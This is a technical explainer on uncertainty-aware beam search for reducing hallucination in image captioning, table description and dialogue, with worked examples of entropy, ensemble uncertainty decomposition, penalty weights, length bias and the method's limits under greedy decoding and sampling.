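# Uncertainty-aware beam search and the limits of token-level uncertainty control in grounded generation

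## Generating text from a source, and how it goes wrong

Uncertainty-aware beam search (UABS) is a method for choosing the words of a language model's output. It penalizes each candidate text for the model's uncertainty in order to reduce hallucination, which here means content that the source material does not support. Xiao and Wang (2021) introduced the method in *On Hallucination and Predictive Uncertainty in Conditional Language Generation* and tested it on image captions and on sentences describing tables. The captions named fewer objects that were absent from the picture, but their quality fell somewhat. A later test on dialogue showed no reliable gain. The cause could be working one token at a time, the uncertainty signal, or the way the test was run. Telling these apart requires knowing how a model turns a source into text and how researchers count the mistakes.

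### Grounded generation

In grounded generation, a model receives a source with the request, and its output should be based on that source. Three grounded generation tasks matter most for uncertainty-aware beam search (UABS).

In image captioning, the source is a photograph and the output is a sentence about it. Much of the research uses MSCOCO, a large collection of photographs with human captions and object labels. *Object Hallucination in Image Captioning* (Rohrbach, Hendricks and colleagues, 2018) shows a typical failure in which a system described a woman on a cell phone as sitting on a bench, though there was no bench in the photograph. Among the systems the paper compares, between 7.4% and 17.7% of captions on the standard test images named at least one object that was not there.

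Table description works the same way, except that the source is a table or a few highlighted cells from it. The ToTTo dataset has about 120,000 training examples, each pairing a Wikipedia table with a one-sentence description. Given a table about Janet Gaynor's Academy Award, Xiao and Wang's model gave the winning film as "janet gaynor" instead of *7th Heaven*.

In knowledge-grounded dialogue, the source is a passage, such as an encyclopedia paragraph about a lighthouse, and the output is the next reply in a conversation. If the paragraph gives only the lighthouse's height and the reply adds a construction date, the date is a hallucination. Dialogue is less tied to its source than the other two tasks, because a natural reply may also include a greeting, joke or question that doesn't come from the passage.

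### Writing one token at a time

A language model takes in text and assigns a probability to every token that could come next. A token is a word or part of a word. To write a sentence, a program runs the model, picks a token, appends it to the text and repeats this until it picks a special token that marks the end. The text written so far is called the prefix.

The probability of a whole output is therefore a product. For a source $x$ and an output $y$ made of tokens $y_1, \dots, y_T$,

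$$p(y \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} p(y_t \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1}).$$

Each factor depends on the source and on the whole prefix, so one bad token can pull later ones after it. Products of many numbers below one also shrink very fast: twenty tokens at probability 0.5 each come to about one in a million. Programs therefore work with the logarithm, which turns the product into a sum:

$$\log p(y \mid x) = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p(y_t \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1}).$$

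The same twenty tokens now score about −13.9. The sum also suits a step-by-step search because extending a prefix by one token only adds one term to its score, as van der Poel, Cotterell and Meister (2022) point out in *Mutual Information Alleviates Hallucinations in Abstractive Summarization*. No term is positive, so adding tokens can never raise a text's score.

An invented example will serve for the rest. The source is a photograph of a cat on a rug, the caption so far reads "a cat on", and the model gives these probabilities:

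| Prefix | Possible next tokens |
|---|---|
| a cat on | a 0.50, the 0.40, top 0.10 |
| a cat on a | bed 0.40, rug 0.35, chair 0.25 |
| a cat on the | rug 0.90, bed 0.10 |

(A real model spreads its probability over tens of thousands of tokens.)

### Entropy

After "a cat on the" the model is nearly sure of the next token, and after "a cat on a" it is not. Entropy puts a number on the difference. It is the average of the negative log-probability over all possible next tokens $v$, each weighted by its own probability:

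$$H = -\sum_{v} p(v)\log p(v).$$

With natural logarithms, the entropy of the flat distribution after "a cat on a" is 0.40 × 0.92 + 0.35 × 1.05 + 0.25 × 1.39, or about 1.08. The maximum for three tokens is log 3, or about 1.10, so the model is nearly as uncertain as it can be among them. The entropy of the peaked distribution after "a cat on the" is 0.90 × 0.105 + 0.10 × 2.30, or about 0.33. If one token had all the probability, the entropy would be zero.

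Entropy describes the whole distribution at a given prefix, so it does not separate good tokens from bad ones. After "a cat on a", for example, "bed" and "rug" have exactly the same entropy. High entropy is not necessarily a problem, either. Xiao and Wang split entropy into two parts, one from the choice among suitable tokens (a rug is also a mat or a carpet) and one from unsuitable tokens that receive some of the probability. Only the second part bears directly on hallucination, and its size cannot be determined from the total.

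### Choosing the tokens

The probabilities do not yet make a text. A decoding method is the rule that turns them into one.

Greedy decoding takes the most probable token at every step. In the example it picks "a", then "bed", so the caption puts the cat on a bed that is not in the photograph. The two choices together have probability 0.50 × 0.40 = 0.20.

Beam search keeps a fixed number of the best-scoring prefixes at each step. With a width of 2, it keeps the prefixes ending in "a" (0.50) and "the" (0.40), and drops "top". It then extends both with every possible next token and ranks the results together: "the rug" at 0.36, "a bed" at 0.20, "a rug" at 0.175, "a chair" at 0.125 and "the bed" at 0.04. The top two stay in the beam. If the caption ends here, the output is "a cat on the rug". Greedy decoding missed this caption because the more likely text began with the second-best first token.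 Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026) single out this drawback in *Beyond Tokens*, a survey of decoding methods. Beam search reduces the problem but doesn't eliminate it, because it never recovers a prefix it has dropped.

Beam search chose the better caption here only because it was more probable. If the model had given "bed" a probability of 0.90 after "the", beam search would have chosen the caption with "bed". In real captioning systems, a wider beam tends to help a little. Rohrbach and colleagues found that a width of 5 gave fewer invented objects than smaller widths for every model with ordinary next-token training. For some models trained to maximise a caption-quality score, the wider beam gave more invented objects. In one, the share of captions with an invented object rose from 10.8% at width 1 to 12.2% at width 5.

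Sampling draws the next token at random, in proportion to its probability. Sampling from the full vocabulary works badly because thousands of very unlikely tokens add up to a real chance of drawing nonsense. Holtzman, Buys and colleagues (2019), in *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*, call these tokens the unreliable tail, and the usual remedy is to remove them before drawing. Top-k sampling keeps the $k$ most probable tokens, rescales their probabilities to sum to one, and draws from them. With $k = 2$, the first step in the example becomes a draw between "a" at 0.56 and "the" at 0.44.

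A fixed $k$ can keep an unlikely token in one context and discard a more likely one in another. At the next step, top-2 sampling keeps "bed" after "the", with probability 0.10, but discards "chair" after "a", with probability 0.25. Holtzman and colleagues proposed nucleus sampling to fix this. It keeps the smallest set of top tokens whose probabilities add up to at least a threshold $p$. At $p = 0.8$ it keeps only "rug" after "the" but all three tokens after "a", because the set widens where the distribution is flat. Many systems also adjust a temperature, a number that sharpens the distribution when set low and flattens it when set high.

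Of these methods, only beam search compares partial texts with each other. Greedy decoding ranks the possible next tokens for a single prefix, while top-k and nucleus sampling sample one next token and continue from it. Uncertainty-aware beam search (UABS) changes how beam search compares candidates by subtracting an uncertainty penalty from each one's score.

The choice of decoding method depends on the task. Holtzman and colleagues distinguish directed generation, where the input tightly limits the output, from open-ended generation, such as storytelling, and place some kinds of dialogue between the two. Beam search is the usual choice for directed tasks like translation and summarisation. On open-ended tasks, it tends to repeat itself. For example, GPT-2 Large continued a story about unicorns by repeating the name of a Mexican university when it used a beam width of 32.

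### Faithful and true

An output is faithful when the source supports it, whether or not the source is right. Maynez, Narayan and colleagues (2020), in *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*, give an example of a detail that is true but unfaithful. A news article about the Conservative candidate for mayor of London never mentions the year of the election, but one model's summary added "2016", which is correct. An output can also be faithful but false, as when a passage names Sydney as the capital of Australia and a reply repeats it.

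Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues (2026), in *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks*, write the two standards as explicit rules for question answering. Under the faithfulness rule, an answer counts as hallucinated if any claim in it lacks support in the reference text. Under the factual rule, it counts only if a claim contradicts the reference or a specific claim is untrue. A correct answer that adds a true detail missing from the reference is therefore hallucinated under the faithfulness rule but not under the factual one. In general question answering, the reference is often only a few words long, so the faithfulness rule marks good answers as hallucinated. For summaries and other grounded tasks, Valjakka and colleagues accept that faithfulness is often the right target, and it is also the target of UABS.

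True additions were rare in the summarisers of 2020. Maynez and colleagues had annotators check four systems' one-sentence summaries of 500 BBC articles. Between 73% and 79% of each system's summaries contained something the article did not support, and over 90% of the material that models added from outside the article was wrong. Of the summaries that journalists had written for the same articles, 76.9% also contained unsupported content, though presumably most of it was true. The models were trained on summaries like these, so they learned to add outside facts without having the journalists' knowledge of which facts to add.

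### Counting unfaithful content

The most direct way to measure unsupported text is to ask people to find it. Maynez and colleagues had three trained annotators mark the unsupported words in each of 2,500 pairs of article and summary. The annotators' agreement, measured by Fleiss's kappa, was between 0.67 and 0.73, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. That is respectable for a task like this.

Many datasets contain only a single human verdict on each whole text, and these verdicts tend to be lenient, even though one unsupported sentence should make a summary unfaithful. In *Averaging Bias*, Zhang, Feng and Zhou (2026) had five language models score every sentence separately in four datasets and compared the scores with the human verdicts. On two datasets, for all five models, the human verdicts followed the average sentence score more closely than the lowest; on the other two, this held for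 three of the five. An annotator then reread 78 sentences that all five models had flagged in summaries people had judged faithful, and found 61 of them unsupported. *Do Benchmarks Underestimate LLM Performance* (2026) similarly reports that adjudicators who reviewed disagreements between human labels and language models mostly sided with the models.

Trained classifiers are cheaper. The most common kind is an entailment classifier, which estimates the probability that the source supports the output. The one built by Maynez and colleagues had a moderate correlation of 0.43 with human faithfulness labels, while measures based on similarity to a reference summary reached 0.20 at best. However, a system can score well on an entailment classifier without doing the task, for instance by copying the article's first sentence. Santillana (2026) argues more generally in *Precision Is Not Faithfulness*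 that a metric that checks only the claims in an output will give a near-perfect score to an output with almost no claims. This makes UABS hard to judge with such metrics, because a method that steers a model toward safe phrasing could raise the score without making the model better at using its source.

Many evaluators now use a general-purpose language model with written instructions to judge faithfulness. *A review of faithfulness metrics for hallucination assessment in Large Language Models* (2025) warns that these models are biased toward rating text as faithful, and that their scores change with the wording of the instructions.

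Captions have a measure of their own. CHAIR (Caption Hallucination Assessment with Image Relevance), from Rohrbach and colleagues, checks the objects that a caption names against annotations of the image. It looks for words belonging to 80 MSCOCO object types, using a synonym list that maps "player" to "person", for example. It then compares them with a list of objects truly present, which it builds from the image's object labels together with the five human captions that *THRONE* (2024) describes. Both are necessary. People write "table" for a coffee table that the labels leave out, and they skip objects that the labels include. CHAIR reports two rates:

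$$\text{CHAIR}_i = \frac{\text{hallucinated objects}}{\text{all objects mentioned}}, \qquad \text{CHAIR}_s = \frac{\text{captions with a hallucinated object}}{\text{all captions}}.$$

The caption with the bench mentions a woman, a phone and a bench. One of these three objects is hallucinated, so $\text{CHAIR}_i$ is 0.33. $\text{CHAIR}_s$ for that caption alone is 1.

CHAIR can miscount objects because it matches words without regard to context. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness of Internal Signals for Hallucination Detection in Vision-Language Models*, still use it as the standard framework, but had to filter out "orange" because CHAIR kept counting the colour as the fruit. It also misses errors about anything other than which objects are present. In an example from *ALOHa* (2024), CHAIR flags nothing when a caption wrongly places a cat on top of a small chair. Like the entailment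 classifier, CHAIR checks only what the caption mentions, so a captioning system can lower its CHAIR score by leaving out objects it is unsure about, even when they are in the image.

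## How uncertainty-aware beam search works

Xiao and Wang expected an uncertainty penalty to remove unsupported content because of how entropy adds up over the vocabulary. Their argument justifies trying the method but does not guarantee that it will work.

### From entropy to hallucination

Consider a single step of generation, and call the source and the prefix together the context, $c$. Some tokens in the vocabulary would add unsupported content if they came next. Write $\mathcal{V}_h$ for the set of these tokens. If a program draws the next token at random from the model's probabilities, the chance of a hallucination is the total probability of the set:

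$$P(\text{hallucination}) = \sum_{v \in \mathcal{V}_h} p(v \mid c).$$

Entropy is also a sum over tokens, so it divides along the same line:

$$H = -\sum_{v \notin \mathcal{V}_h} p(v \mid c)\log p(v \mid c) \;-\; \sum_{v \in \mathcal{V}_h} p(v \mid c)\log p(v \mid c).$$

The first sum covers the suitable tokens, and the second covers the unsupported ones. Xiao and Wang say unsupported tokens might receive some of the probability because the context is confusing or the model has had too little training.

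In the cat example, the photograph shows a rug, so "bed" and "chair" are unsupported. After "a cat on a", the chance of a hallucination is 0.65, and the entropy is 1.08, with 0.37 from "rug" and 0.71 from the other two words. After "a cat on the", the chance of a hallucination is 0.10, and the entropy is 0.33, with 0.09 from "rug" and 0.23 from the other two. Hallucination is more likely in the context with higher entropy, which is the pattern UABS relies on.

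The pattern is easy to break. If we swap the two probabilities after "the", so that "bed" has 0.90 and "rug" has 0.10, the entropy is still 0.33, but a hallucination is nine times as likely. If the model instead divides its probability equally among "rug", "mat" and "carpet", the entropy rises to 1.10, but there is no chance of a hallucination.

Even the second sum alone would be an unreliable measure of hallucination risk, because $-p \log p$ is zero at $p = 0$, peaks at about $p = 0.37$, and falls back to zero at $p = 1$. If the model gives "bed" a probability of 0.99, the unsupported part of the entropy is only 0.01, although the hallucination is almost certain.

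Xiao and Wang concede that the formula doesn't imply that the chance of hallucination always rises with uncertainty. They derive the weaker result that this chance can be near zero only if the second sum is too, so a context with a large second sum can't be safe. A second sum near zero doesn't guarantee safety, though, as the confident "bed" shows. To get a usable method, they add the intuition that the more uncertain a prediction is, the more likely it is that some of the probability has gone to unsuitable tokens. This is an empirical claim, and they tested it on captions before basing the search method on it.

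In practice, a program also can't list $\mathcal{V}_h$ for an arbitrary context, since that would require already knowing which statements the source supports. Xiao and Wang therefore use a different division, which a program can calculate from the predictions of several models.

### Dividing uncertainty with an ensemble

Suppose several models have learned the same task separately. If each splits its probability between "rug" and "mat", the uncertainty comes from the language, which has two good words for the same thing. If one model is nearly sure of "rug" and another of "bed", at least one of them has learned something wrong about pictures like this.

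Let the ensemble have $M$ models, let $p_m$ be the next-token distribution of model $m$, and let $\bar p$ be the average of these distributions. With $H$ for entropy as before, the three quantities are

$$u_{\text{total}} = H(\bar p), \qquad u_{\text{aleatoric}} = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} H(p_m), \qquad u_{\text{epistemic}} = u_{\text{total}} - u_{\text{aleatoric}}.$$

Aleatoric uncertainty is the average spread of the individual predictions. Epistemic uncertainty is the extra spread that comes from averaging them, and it is entirely due to disagreement between the models. It ranges from zero, when all the models give the same distribution, to $\log M$, or about 1.61 for five models. In information theory, it is the mutual information between the next token and the choice of model, which is the average drop in uncertainty about the token from knowing which model to use.

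*Uncertainty Estimation in Autoregressive Structured Prediction* (Malinin and Gales, 2020) calls the two parts data uncertainty and knowledge uncertainty, which are perhaps clearer names. *TokUR* (Zhang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) uses the example of a request to name a city in the UK. This request has high data uncertainty because it has many right answers, and more training would not reduce their number. More training could, in principle, reduce knowledge uncertainty.

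Xiao and Wang illustrate the difference with three models and three possible tokens. In their first case, all three models give every token a probability of one third. Each model's entropy is $\log 3$, or 1.10, and so is the entropy of the average, so the epistemic uncertainty is zero. In their second case, each model gives 0.98 to a different token and 0.01 to each of the others. Each model's entropy is 0.98 × 0.020 + 2 × 0.01 × 4.61, or about 0.11. Each token's average probability is (0.98 + 0.01 + 0.01)/3, or one third, so the entropy of the average is still 1.10. The difference of 0.99 is the epistemic uncertainty. The table adds two more cases, which show where the measure is weak.

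| Predictions of the three models | Total | Aleatoric | Epistemic |
|---|---|---|---|
| All flat: 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 | 1.10 | 1.10 | 0 |
| Each gives 0.98 to a different token | 1.10 | 0.11 | 0.99 |
| Each gives 0.5 to a different token, 0.3 and 0.2 to the others | 1.10 | 1.03 | 0.07 |
| All give 0.98 to the same token | 0.11 | 0.11 | 0 |

(In the third case the values rotate, so that every token gets 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 once.)

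A penalty on total uncertainty treats the first three cases alike. A penalty on aleatoric uncertainty falls mainly on the first and third, and a penalty on epistemic uncertainty falls almost entirely on the second. If hallucinations come from gaps in what the models have learned, the epistemic penalty makes more sense, because it leaves the choice between "rug" and "mat" alone. Xiao and Wang, whose captioning results favoured the epistemic penalty, suggest a similar explanation, that an aleatoric penalty pushes the search toward low-entropy predictions everywhere, including where human writers vary.

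In the third case, the models have three different favourites, yet their epistemic uncertainty is only 0.07, about a fourteenth of the value in the second case. This is a known defect of the measure. The survey *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (Gillis and Trappenberg, 2026) reports the criticism that the measure can stay low despite disagreement when the individual predictions are diffuse. The fourth case looks safe by every measure, but if the shared favourite is "bed", it is a hallucination that no comparison between these models can reveal.

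Gillis and Trappenberg also caution that the division between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty is a modelling convention, since the same variation can count as either depending on the kind of model and its inputs. For example, a captioning model that receives only a coarse summary of the photograph may be unable to tell a rug from a bed. All five copies would then split probability between the two words in the same way, and the resulting uncertainty would count as aleatoric under the formula, even though a model with access to the image's details could tell them apart.

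A different choice of ensemble would change the numbers too. In theory, the formulas require an average over every setting of the model's weights that is plausible given the training data. No one can compute that average for a neural network, so researchers approximate it with a handful of trained models. Xiao and Wang use deep ensembles, whose members train independently from different random starting weights. Gillis and Trappenberg describe these as the de facto gold standard for measuring uncertainty, because independent training runs tend to end in distinctly different solutions, so their disagreement is more informative than disagreement among near-copies.

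### One step of the search

Ordinary beam search ranks candidates by log-probability. UABS ranks them by

$$s(y) = \log p(y \mid x) - \lambda\, u(y \mid x), \qquad u(y \mid x) = \sum_{t=1}^{T} u_t,$$

where $u_t$ is the uncertainty of the prediction at position $t$ and $\lambda \ge 0$ is the penalty weight. Xiao and Wang define $u(y \mid x)$ only as the candidate's aggregated uncertainty. A running sum is the plain reading, since they subtract it from the running log-probability at every step and describe the method as limiting the total uncertainty of the text. The term $u_t$ can be any of the three kinds. With $\lambda = 0$ the method is ordinary beam search.

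A step with beam width $B$ goes as follows:

1. Run every model in the ensemble on each of the $B$ prefixes, and extend each prefix with every token in the vocabulary.
2. Average the models' probabilities, and add the logarithm of each token's average probability to the log-probability of its prefix.
3. Calculate the uncertainty at each prefix from the same predictions, add it to the prefix's running total, and subtract $\lambda$ times that total from the score of every extension.
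4. Rank the extensions of all the prefixes together and keep the best $B$.

With a vocabulary of 30,000 tokens and a width of 5, step 4 ranks 150,000 candidates.

The cat example shows the arithmetic if we treat its probabilities as ensemble averages and penalize total uncertainty. The first step, after "a cat on", has an entropy of 0.94, which all candidates share. The second step adds 1.08 to the candidates that continue from "a" and 0.33 to those that continue from "the".

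| Continuation | Log-probability | Accumulated uncertainty | Score at λ = 1 | Score at λ = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| the rug | −1.02 | 1.27 | −2.29 | −6.10 |
| a bed | −1.61 | 2.02 | −3.63 | −9.70 |
| a rug | −1.74 | 2.02 | −3.77 | −9.84 |
| a chair | −2.08 | 2.02 | −4.10 | −10.17 |
| the bed | −3.22 | 1.27 | −4.49 | −8.29 |

At $\lambda = 1$, a beam of width 2 keeps "the rug" and "a bed", as ordinary beam search does. At $\lambda = 4$, it keeps "the rug" and "the bed". The larger penalty replaces one caption that mentions a bed with another, and the correct "a rug" now ranks below the incorrect "the bed".

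This happens because every continuation of "a cat on the" has the same accumulated uncertainty, so "the bed" benefits from the model's confidence in "the rug". The penalty can move all the continuations of one prefix up or down relative to those of another, but it can't change the order of two continuations of the same prefix. This also limits its use with greedy decoding and sampling. Xiao and Wang acknowledge this in their discussion, where they say that token-level analysis may be restrictive because uncertainty corresponds to the context and not to the predicted token.

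The penalty also takes effect one step late. Choosing "a" leads to an uncertain position, but the score reflects this only at the next step, when the search extends "a cat on a" and calculates the entropy there. The penalty can help only if the beam still contains a better alternative by then. In the example it does, because "the" was the second-best first token. If "the" had ranked third, a beam of width 2 would have dropped it before any difference in uncertainty appeared, and no penalty weight could have brought it back.

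Ordinary beam search already lowers the score for uncertainty, and the penalty lowers it further. The average log-probability of a token sampled from a distribution is exactly minus the distribution's entropy, so a penalty on total uncertainty with $\lambda = 1$ doubles the average amount subtracted from the score at each step. Averaging the models in an ensemble also lowers the score of tokens they disagree on, even without the penalty. When three confident models each favour a different token, each of those tokens has an average probability of about 0.33 and a log-probability of −1.10, whereas any one of the models alone gives its top token a log-probability of −0.02. A fair test of the penalty therefore has to compare it with the same ensemble at $\lambda = 0$, because a comparison with a single model would also include the effect of averaging.

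Theory gives some support for adding up token uncertainties. By the chain rule of entropy, the uncertainty over whole texts equals the sum of the uncertainties at each position, averaged over the possible prefixes. Zhang and colleagues use this to prove that the sum along one randomly sampled response is an unbiased estimate of the model's uncertainty about the request, meaning that the sums average out to the right value over many sampled responses. Their proof assumes that each step samples new model weights.

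The theorem does not fully justify UABS. It concerns the average over random responses, while a beam contains the few texts with the best scores. Malinin and Gales therefore treat beam candidates as a skewed sample and weight each by its probability before estimating anything from them. More importantly, the average measures how uncertain the model is about the source as a whole, while UABS compares candidates for the same source. The theorem does not establish whether the candidate with the lowest sum is the most faithful. Zhang and colleagues argue that the sum along a particular response is informative because each term depends on the prefix, but this also needs to be tested experimentally.

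### Setting the penalty weight

Take two candidates of the same length. Candidate A has a log-probability of −2.0 and an accumulated uncertainty of 0.30. Candidate B has a log-probability of −2.3 and an accumulated uncertainty of 0.05. Without a penalty, A wins. B overtakes it only when the penalty's effect on the difference in uncertainty, 0.25, exceeds the difference in log-probability, 0.3:

$$\lambda > \frac{-2.0 - (-2.3)}{0.30 - 0.05} = 1.2.$$

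| λ | Score of A | Score of B | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −2.00 | −2.30 | A |
| 0.2 | −2.06 | −2.31 | A |
| 1.2 | −2.36 | −2.36 | tie |
| 10 | −5.00 | −2.80 | B |

The penalty multiplies each candidate's probability by $e^{-\lambda u}$. Without it, A is about 1.35 times as probable as B. At $\lambda = 0.2$ the penalty shifts this ratio in B's favour by a factor of only 1.05, so A still ranks first. At $\lambda = 10$ the factor is about 12, and B ranks first.

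The effect of a penalty weight depends on the scale of the uncertainty it multiplies, so Xiao and Wang used different ranges of weights for different types of uncertainty. They tried seven weights from 0.1 to 4.0 for aleatoric and total uncertainty, and 10, 20, 40 and 80 for epistemic uncertainty. Models that share an architecture and training data agree at most positions, so their epistemic uncertainty is usually a small fraction of the total and needs a much larger weight to have a comparable effect.

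The ceiling of $\log M$ shows how far apart the ranges of $\lambda$ are. In an ensemble of five, the epistemic uncertainty at one position can't exceed 1.61, which it reaches only if every model is certain of a different token. This maximum disagreement multiplies a candidate's probability by about 0.72 at $\lambda = 0.2$ and by about one ten-millionth at $\lambda = 10$. The weight of 0.2 belongs to the range for aleatoric and total uncertainty, but *Sequence-Level Certainty Reduces Hallucination In Knowledge-Grounded Dialogue Generation* (Wan, Wu and colleagues, 2023) reports using it with epistemic uncertainty in the later test on dialogue.

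Implementation details also change the scale. Entropy is 1.44 times as large in bits as with natural logarithms. A program that averages the uncertainty over a ten-token text but sums the log-probability needs an uncertainty weight ten times as large for the same effect. Using two models instead of five lowers the maximum epistemic uncertainty from 1.61 to 0.69.

A weight also may not carry over from one model to another. *(Implicit) Ensembles of Ensembles* (2024) describes a collapse of epistemic uncertainty in large models. As Gillis and Trappenberg describe this work, nominally independent ensemble members can behave like far fewer models, which shrinks their measured disagreement. If this happens, a weight that suits a small captioning model will be too weak for a larger one, and anyone applying UABS to a new model will have to find the weight again.

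Trying several penalty weights $\lambda$ on held-out examples, as Xiao and Wang did, shows how each affects both faithfulness and quality. It also helps to check how often the penalty changes the output. If nearly every text is identical to the output at $\lambda = 0$, which is ordinary beam search, the experiment has barely tested the penalty.

### Why the penalty favours short texts

Beam search favors short outputs even without a penalty, because adding tokens can never raise a text's log-probability. The tutorial *Neural Machine Translation and Sequence-to-sequence Models* (2017) notes that widening the beam makes this bias worse, because a more thorough search is more likely to find the short texts.

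*Correcting Length Bias in Neural Machine Translation* (2018) explains the effect as a budget. At each step, the score for ending the text limits how much more log-probability a longer text can lose and still outscore the shorter one. In its example, about British women winning Olympic gold in rowing, the empty translation has a log-probability of −10.1 and beats any real translation that scores lower. A narrow beam hides the problem because the empty translation initially ranks 622nd and is dropped immediately.

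UABS tends to penalize longer outputs more, because uncertainty is never negative and each position can only add to the penalty. Suppose that a good translation of twelve tokens, counting the end marker, has a log-probability of −8.0, and that the empty translation, which has only the end marker, has a log-probability of −10.1. Suppose also that every position in both has an epistemic uncertainty of 0.02. The good translation wins without a penalty. At $\lambda = 10$, the penalty lowers its score by 2.4 to −10.4, but lowers the empty translation's score by only 0.2 to −10.3. The empty translation now wins, even though the model is equally uncertain at every position in both.

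This does not affect the ranking of unfinished candidates within a step, because they all have the same number of tokens. The bias enters when the search compares a finished text with a longer one. A caption that ends after "a vase with flowers" avoids the uncertainty of every token in "on top of a table", whether or not the picture shows a table. Ending early can therefore remove either a hallucination or a true detail.

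In captioning, the effect on length was small. For one of Xiao and Wang's models, the average caption fell from 9.31 tokens without a penalty to 9.12 with the heaviest epistemic penalty, a drop of 2%. Human captions averaged 10.44 tokens, so ordinary beam search was already producing captions more than a token shorter. Aleatoric penalties did not shorten the captions, and the heaviest one lengthened them slightly to 9.43 tokens, partly because the model began to produce a stock sentence about there being no image. However, captions in this dataset are all of similar length, which leaves less room for the bias toward short outputs than dialogue replies do. Xiao and Wang list shorter and poorer text as a likely side effect of the method.

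Translation researchers have standard corrections, and the UABS objective as printed includes none of them. *Neural Machine Translation* (2019), a review of the field, describes two that would fit. One divides the score by the length of the text, $|y|$, which for UABS would give

$$s(y) = \frac{\log p(y \mid x) - \lambda\, u(y \mid x)}{|y|}.$$

The other adds a fixed reward for every word. Malinin and Gales likewise divide their uncertainty measures by length before comparing texts, since length alone can increase a text's entropy.

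Dividing by length also dilutes the penalty for uncertain tokens. Suppose that one object in a caption has an uncertainty of 0.50 and the other tokens have none. The average uncertainty is 0.10 in a caption of five tokens and 0.05 in a caption of ten, so adding five tokens with no uncertainty halves the penalty for the doubtful object. The fixed reward avoids this dilution, but its size has to grow with $\lambda$. An extra token raises the score only if the reward exceeds the token's negative log-probability plus $\lambda$ times its uncertainty, so a reward that balances the length at $\lambda = 10$ is too small at $\lambda = 80$.

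### The cost of five models

Xiao and Wang trained five models for each of four captioning architectures and another five for describing tables. Training this many was practical because the models were small by later standards. Each table model, for example, was a recurrent network with 512 hidden units in each half.

An ensemble of $M$ models takes $M$ times as much training, memory and storage as a single model. Gillis and Trappenberg note that this can be prohibitive when even one training run is expensive. Five models is a common size, and each additional model helps less. A language model with 8 billion parameters takes up about 16 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter, so five of them need about 80 gigabytes before storing any prefixes.

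Generation is also slower. With a beam width of 5, ordinary beam search computes five next-token distributions per step, while UABS with five models computes 25. The models must also run in lockstep, because no prefix can be extended until the predictions from every model have been combined. Daheim, Meister and colleagues (2025) point out in *Uncertainty-Aware Decoding with Minimum Bayes Risk* that it can be hard to fit all the models on one graphics processor, and that spreading them over several adds heavy communication. They add that combining models token by token is impossible with commercial services that do not return token probabilities. Methods that let each model finish its own text and then compare the results avoid both problems.

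There are cheaper ways to imitate an ensemble, but most of them save money by making the members more alike, and UABS with an epistemic penalty depends on their differences. Gillis and Trappenberg review several:

- Monte Carlo dropout runs one network several times and switches off a random selection of its units each time. It needs no extra training, but the runs stay close to a single solution and tend to underestimate epistemic uncertainty.
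- Snapshot ensembles save several versions of a model during one training run. These usually remain variations on the same solution.
- BatchEnsemble gives each member a small adjustment to a shared set of weights. Recent work found its members nearly identical in behaviour.
- Last-layer ensembles share the whole network except for the output layer, so their members can't disagree about how to represent the input.

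Zhang and colleagues avoid retraining by adding small random changes to the weights in the attention layers of an existing language model. They treat the altered copies as an ensemble and calculate the same three uncertainties at each token, while the unaltered model generates the text. This approach makes the calculation possible for current language models, though each altered copy still has to make its own prediction. Larger changes to the weights produce more disagreement, so the size of the changes adds another arbitrary scale, which the penalty weight would also have to suit.

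It is also unclear whether this disagreement measures the same thing as disagreement between separately trained models. Zhang and colleagues had a small language model write texts about factual subjects, ranked them by uncertainty, and checked the individual claims in the more certain half. Across all the texts, 52.4% of claims were correct. This share rose to 61.5% in the half with the lowest aleatoric uncertainty but fell to 45.3% in the half with the lowest epistemic uncertainty. On mathematical problems, the three measures performed almost equally well. The preference for epistemic uncertainty in UABS is based on ensembles of separately trained models, and a substitute that needs less computation may reverse it.

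## Which decoding methods can use the uncertainty penalty

The penalty has no effect on greedy decoding or ordinary sampling, even with five well-trained models. This follows from the definition of entropy and applies to any model.

### Why the penalty is constant within a prefix

Take a prefix $y$ whose accumulated uncertainty so far is $U(y)$. Let $c$ stand for the source together with this prefix, and let $u(c)$ be the uncertainty of the next prediction. Under the UABS objective, the prefix extended by a token $v$ has the score

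$$s(yv) = \log p(y \mid x) + \log p(v \mid c) - \lambda\,[\,U(y) + u(c)\,].$$

Only the second term depends on $v$. Entropy is a sum over the whole vocabulary, so $u(c)$ has a single value at each prefix, whichever token comes next. The same is true of aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty, since both are calculated from entropies. For two tokens $v$ and $w$ after the same prefix, then,

$$s(yv) - s(yw) = \log p(v \mid c) - \log p(w \mid c),$$

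and $\lambda$ has dropped out. If the two tokens extend different prefixes, the difference also contains $\lambda$ times the gap between the prefixes' accumulated uncertainties. The penalty can therefore rank prefixes against each other, but not the tokens that might follow one of them.

"A cat on a bed" and "a cat on a rug" therefore have the same accumulated uncertainty up to and including "bed" or "rug", and can differ only in the uncertainty that follows. If both captions end there, the penalty favours whichever word leaves the model more certain that the caption is over, which has little to do with what is in the photograph.

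### Greedy decoding and sampling

The penalty subtracts the same number from every extension of a prefix, so it cannot change the choice made by greedy decoding, which extends only one prefix. Beam search with a width of 1 is the same as greedy decoding, according to *Generation strategies*, Hugging Face's guide to its Transformers library for running language models. The library uses greedy decoding by default, so a user who adds the penalty without widening the beam will get the same text as before. Switching from one model to an ensemble can still change the text, but only because the ensemble averages the probabilities.

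In sampling, subtracting $\lambda u(c)$ from each log-probability multiplies each probability by $e^{-\lambda u(c)}$. The results no longer sum to one, so the program has to divide them by their total before it draws a token:

$$\frac{p(v \mid c)\,e^{-\lambda u(c)}}{\sum_{w} p(w \mid c)\,e^{-\lambda u(c)}} = \frac{p(v \mid c)}{\sum_{w} p(w \mid c)} = p(v \mid c).$$

The entropy after "a cat on a" is 1.08, so a penalty weight of 1 multiplies every probability by 0.34. "Bed" falls from 0.40 to 0.136, "rug" from 0.35 to 0.119 and "chair" from 0.25 to 0.085. Dividing these reduced values by their total of 0.34 restores the original probabilities.

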